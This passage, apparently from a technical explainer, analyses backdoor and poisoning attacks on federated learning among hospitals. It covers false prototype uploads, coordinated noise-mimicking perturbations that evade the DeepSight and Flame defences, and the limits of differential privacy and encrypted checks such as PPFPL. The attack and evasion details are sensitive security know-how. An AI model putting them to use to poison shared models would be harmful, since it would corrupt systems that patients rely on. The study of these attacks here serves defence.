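| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 12% | 60% | 87% | 89.8% and 91.9% |
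| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 46% | 77% | 66.0% and 62.4% |

The success rate is the share of triggered images that honest clients' models put in the attacker's chosen class. When the attacker controlled 40 per cent of the clients, BAPFL's success rate rose only to between 82 and 91 per cent, so the first two malicious clients accounted for most of it. On two of the datasets, accuracy on normal images changed little, so a hospital that tested only normal images would have seen nothing wrong.

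Zeng and colleagues didn't test the optimised trigger without the shifted prototypes. Attackers can often find a pattern that fools a network without interfering with its training, so some of BAPFL's success may come from the trigger alone. The middle column is better evidence that false prototypes do harm, because the trigger there is the same as in the earlier attack and only the uploads differ.

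### What privacy noise does to a false upload

An honest hospital applies differential privacy to its own records, and the guarantee for its patients holds even if every other participant is dishonest. Differential privacy does not stop a dishonest participant from skipping the clipping and noise, inventing its photographs or uploading any vector it likes. In FedProto, a dishonest participant can also exaggerate how many examples it has, which gives its prototype more weight in the average.

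A trusted server can limit the damage by clipping every prototype it receives to length *R* and giving all *M* clients equal weight. One client can then move the global prototype by at most 2*R*/*M*, which is a tenth of *R* with 20 clients. If the server also adds noise scaled to this amount, the global prototypes satisfy client-level differential privacy, and this guarantee does restrict attackers. Suppose a harmful outcome, such as a working backdoor, would have probability *q* if *k* particular clients behaved honestly. With δ at zero, the most they can raise it to by misbehaving is

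$$q' \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,q$$

If *q* is 1 per cent and ε is 1, one malicious client can raise the probability to at most 2.7 per cent, two to 7.4 per cent and four to 55 per cent. For five or more, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and so sets no limit.

Differential privacy noise is too large to be practical for a small group of hospitals. For ε = 1, 20 rounds and 512-number prototypes, 20 hospitals would need noise about 50 times as long as the longest possible global prototype, even if each hospital contributed to only one class. It would take about 990 clients to reduce the noise to the prototype's maximum length. Clipping alone distorts the prototypes much less and still stops one client from dominating the average, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that the noise does.

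Noise that hospitals add before uploading makes clipping less effective. In the earlier example, with *R* = 10 and 100 photographs, an honest hospital's noisy prototype has a length of about 99. If the server clips uploads to a length of 10, it shrinks the honest signal to a tenth of its size. If the server allows lengths up to 100, an attacker can send a vector of that length in any direction. After averaging over 20 hospitals, this vector moves the global prototype by 5 in the chosen direction, while the honest hospitals' noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 1. The false upload passes a length check, but it would be easy to detect if the server's operators knew which direction to examine.

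In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoor attacks on federated learning in which clients add differential privacy noise to their model updates. Earlier studies had concluded that differential privacy makes backdoors harder to plant, but Li and colleagues found that this depends on whether the malicious clients add the noise properly. They compared attackers that skip the noise, attackers that add it as honest clients do, and attackers that coordinate. The coordinated attackers add perturbations that look like privacy noise in each update but cancel out when the server combines the updates.

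The table shows results on MNIST at ε = 5, with six malicious clients among the 30 in each round. DeepSight and Flame are defences that try to remove malicious updates before the server averages the rest:

| What the malicious clients add | Success with no defence | Success against DeepSight | Success against Flame | Malicious updates kept by DeepSight and Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.95% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 4% and 2% |
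| Ordinary privacy noise | 96.6% | 95.6% | 69.3% | 100% and 37% |
| Coordinated perturbations | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% and 92% |

Without noise, the malicious updates resembled one another so closely that both defences caught nearly all of them. With ordinary noise, all the updates looked about equally random. Across four datasets and six defences, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57.5 per cent for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9 per cent for those who added none.

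The attack is harder to conceal when honest clients add less noise for it to imitate. At ε = 10, where there was less noise, three of the six defences cut the coordinated attack's success on MNIST to between 11 and 14 per cent. Hospitals can therefore find attackers more easily if they add less noise, but this weakens their patients' privacy. Coordination also needs several malicious clients. With only two, the perturbations have to be exact opposites, and one defence, MESAS, reduced the attack's success to about 4 per cent.

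Li and colleagues tried adding more noise at the server. Enough noise lowered the attack's success from 99.91 to 42.45 per cent, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 88.24 to 11.18 per cent, which is close to guessing. Randomly discarding some updates reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success.

These experiments used model updates, so the results may not carry over exactly to prototypes. But a server averages prototypes too, so perturbations that sum to zero would still cancel. Heavy noise from honest hospitals might also weaken an attack like BAPFL, because the attacker would have only a noisy global prototype to aim its trigger at. Zeng and colleagues tested BAPFL without privacy noise.

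### Checking uploads without reading them

Most defences against poisoning compare individual uploads, which secure aggregation hides from the server. When hospitals use secure aggregation to split the privacy noise among themselves, the server cannot pick out a false prototype. Li and colleagues point out that hiding the uploads does not change their sum, so a backdoor remains intact.

*PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to check prototypes while they remain encrypted. It uses two servers, the Aggregator and the Verifier, and assumes that they don't collude. Each client scales its prototypes to length 1, encrypts them so that only the Verifier can decrypt them, and sends them to the Aggregator. The encryption lets the Aggregator do arithmetic on prototypes it can't read. The Aggregator masks the prototypes with random numbers before passing them to the Verifier.

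Together, the servers first check that every prototype has length 1, and exclude any client that fails. They average the remaining prototypes for a class to get a reference vector, then measure the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each client's prototype and the reference. A prototype whose similarity falls below a threshold χ gets no weight, and the others get a weight equal to their similarity. The global prototype is then

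$$P = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \ge \chi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This limits an attacker's influence but doesn't eliminate it. If four of 20 clients are malicious and all the honest prototypes point the same way, a plain average of length-1 prototypes could let the attackers turn the global prototype by about 14 degrees in one round. With similarity weights and χ = 0, they could still turn it by nearly 8 degrees. Honest clients then train towards the new direction, so the attackers can turn it further in the next round.

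Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the system with 20 clients, each holding about three classes. The malicious clients scrambled the features or labels of their own training data. On CIFAR-10, with features scrambled, honest clients' average accuracy was:

| Malicious clients | No checks | Length check only | Length and similarity checks, χ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.53% | 81.61% | 83.57% |
| 40% | 78.00% | 80.74% | 83.05% |

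The checks help, but the attack did little damage without them. Accuracy stayed high even when 60 or 80 per cent of the clients were malicious, though the system assumes an honest majority. The researchers attribute this to honest clients relying heavily on their own data. Noise barely affected FedProto's accuracy in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, probably for the same reason. A model that hardly uses shared prototypes is difficult to poison through them, but it also gains little from sharing.

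Scrambled data is also a crude attack, because it produces prototypes that point in obviously wrong directions. Zeng and colleagues tested BAPFL's more carefully made prototypes against FedPD, another prototype system that uses cosine similarity to resist poisoning, and the backdoor still worked on 65 to 79 per cent of triggered images. PPFPL's similarity check might do better, but a test with scrambled data isn't enough to establish that.

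Privacy noise would also interfere with the similarity check. Suppose two honest hospitals have identical true prototypes of the maximum length, and each adds the noise required for ε = 1 and 20 rounds. With 100 photographs per class, their noisy prototypes would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.01. This is smaller than the chance variation between unrelated vectors of 512 numbers, so the servers could not tell agreement from disagreement. With 1,000 photographs per class, the similarity would be about 0.5 and the check would work, so rare classes are again the hardest to protect.

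PPFPL uses encryption instead of noise, which avoids this problem but protects against fewer attackers. Every client decrypts the global prototypes, so a participant that knows the other contributions can still subtract them. All the clients also share one decryption key. After the check, the Aggregator holds each prototype in a form this key can decrypt, so a single hospital colluding with the Aggregator could read everyone's prototypes. Encryption takes modest computing time because prototypes are short. It took 0.62 seconds per iteration, compared with 1.72 seconds for PBFL, which encrypts model updates in the same way.

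*ZORRO* (2025) has clients in split learning run the backdoor check on themselves and provide a zero-knowledge proof that they ran it correctly, without revealing their model's parameters. In principle, a hospital could use the same kind of proof to show that it had clipped its feature vectors before secure aggregation. The proof would cover only the calculation, so a hospital that correctly clipped and averaged the feature vectors of invented photographs would still pass.
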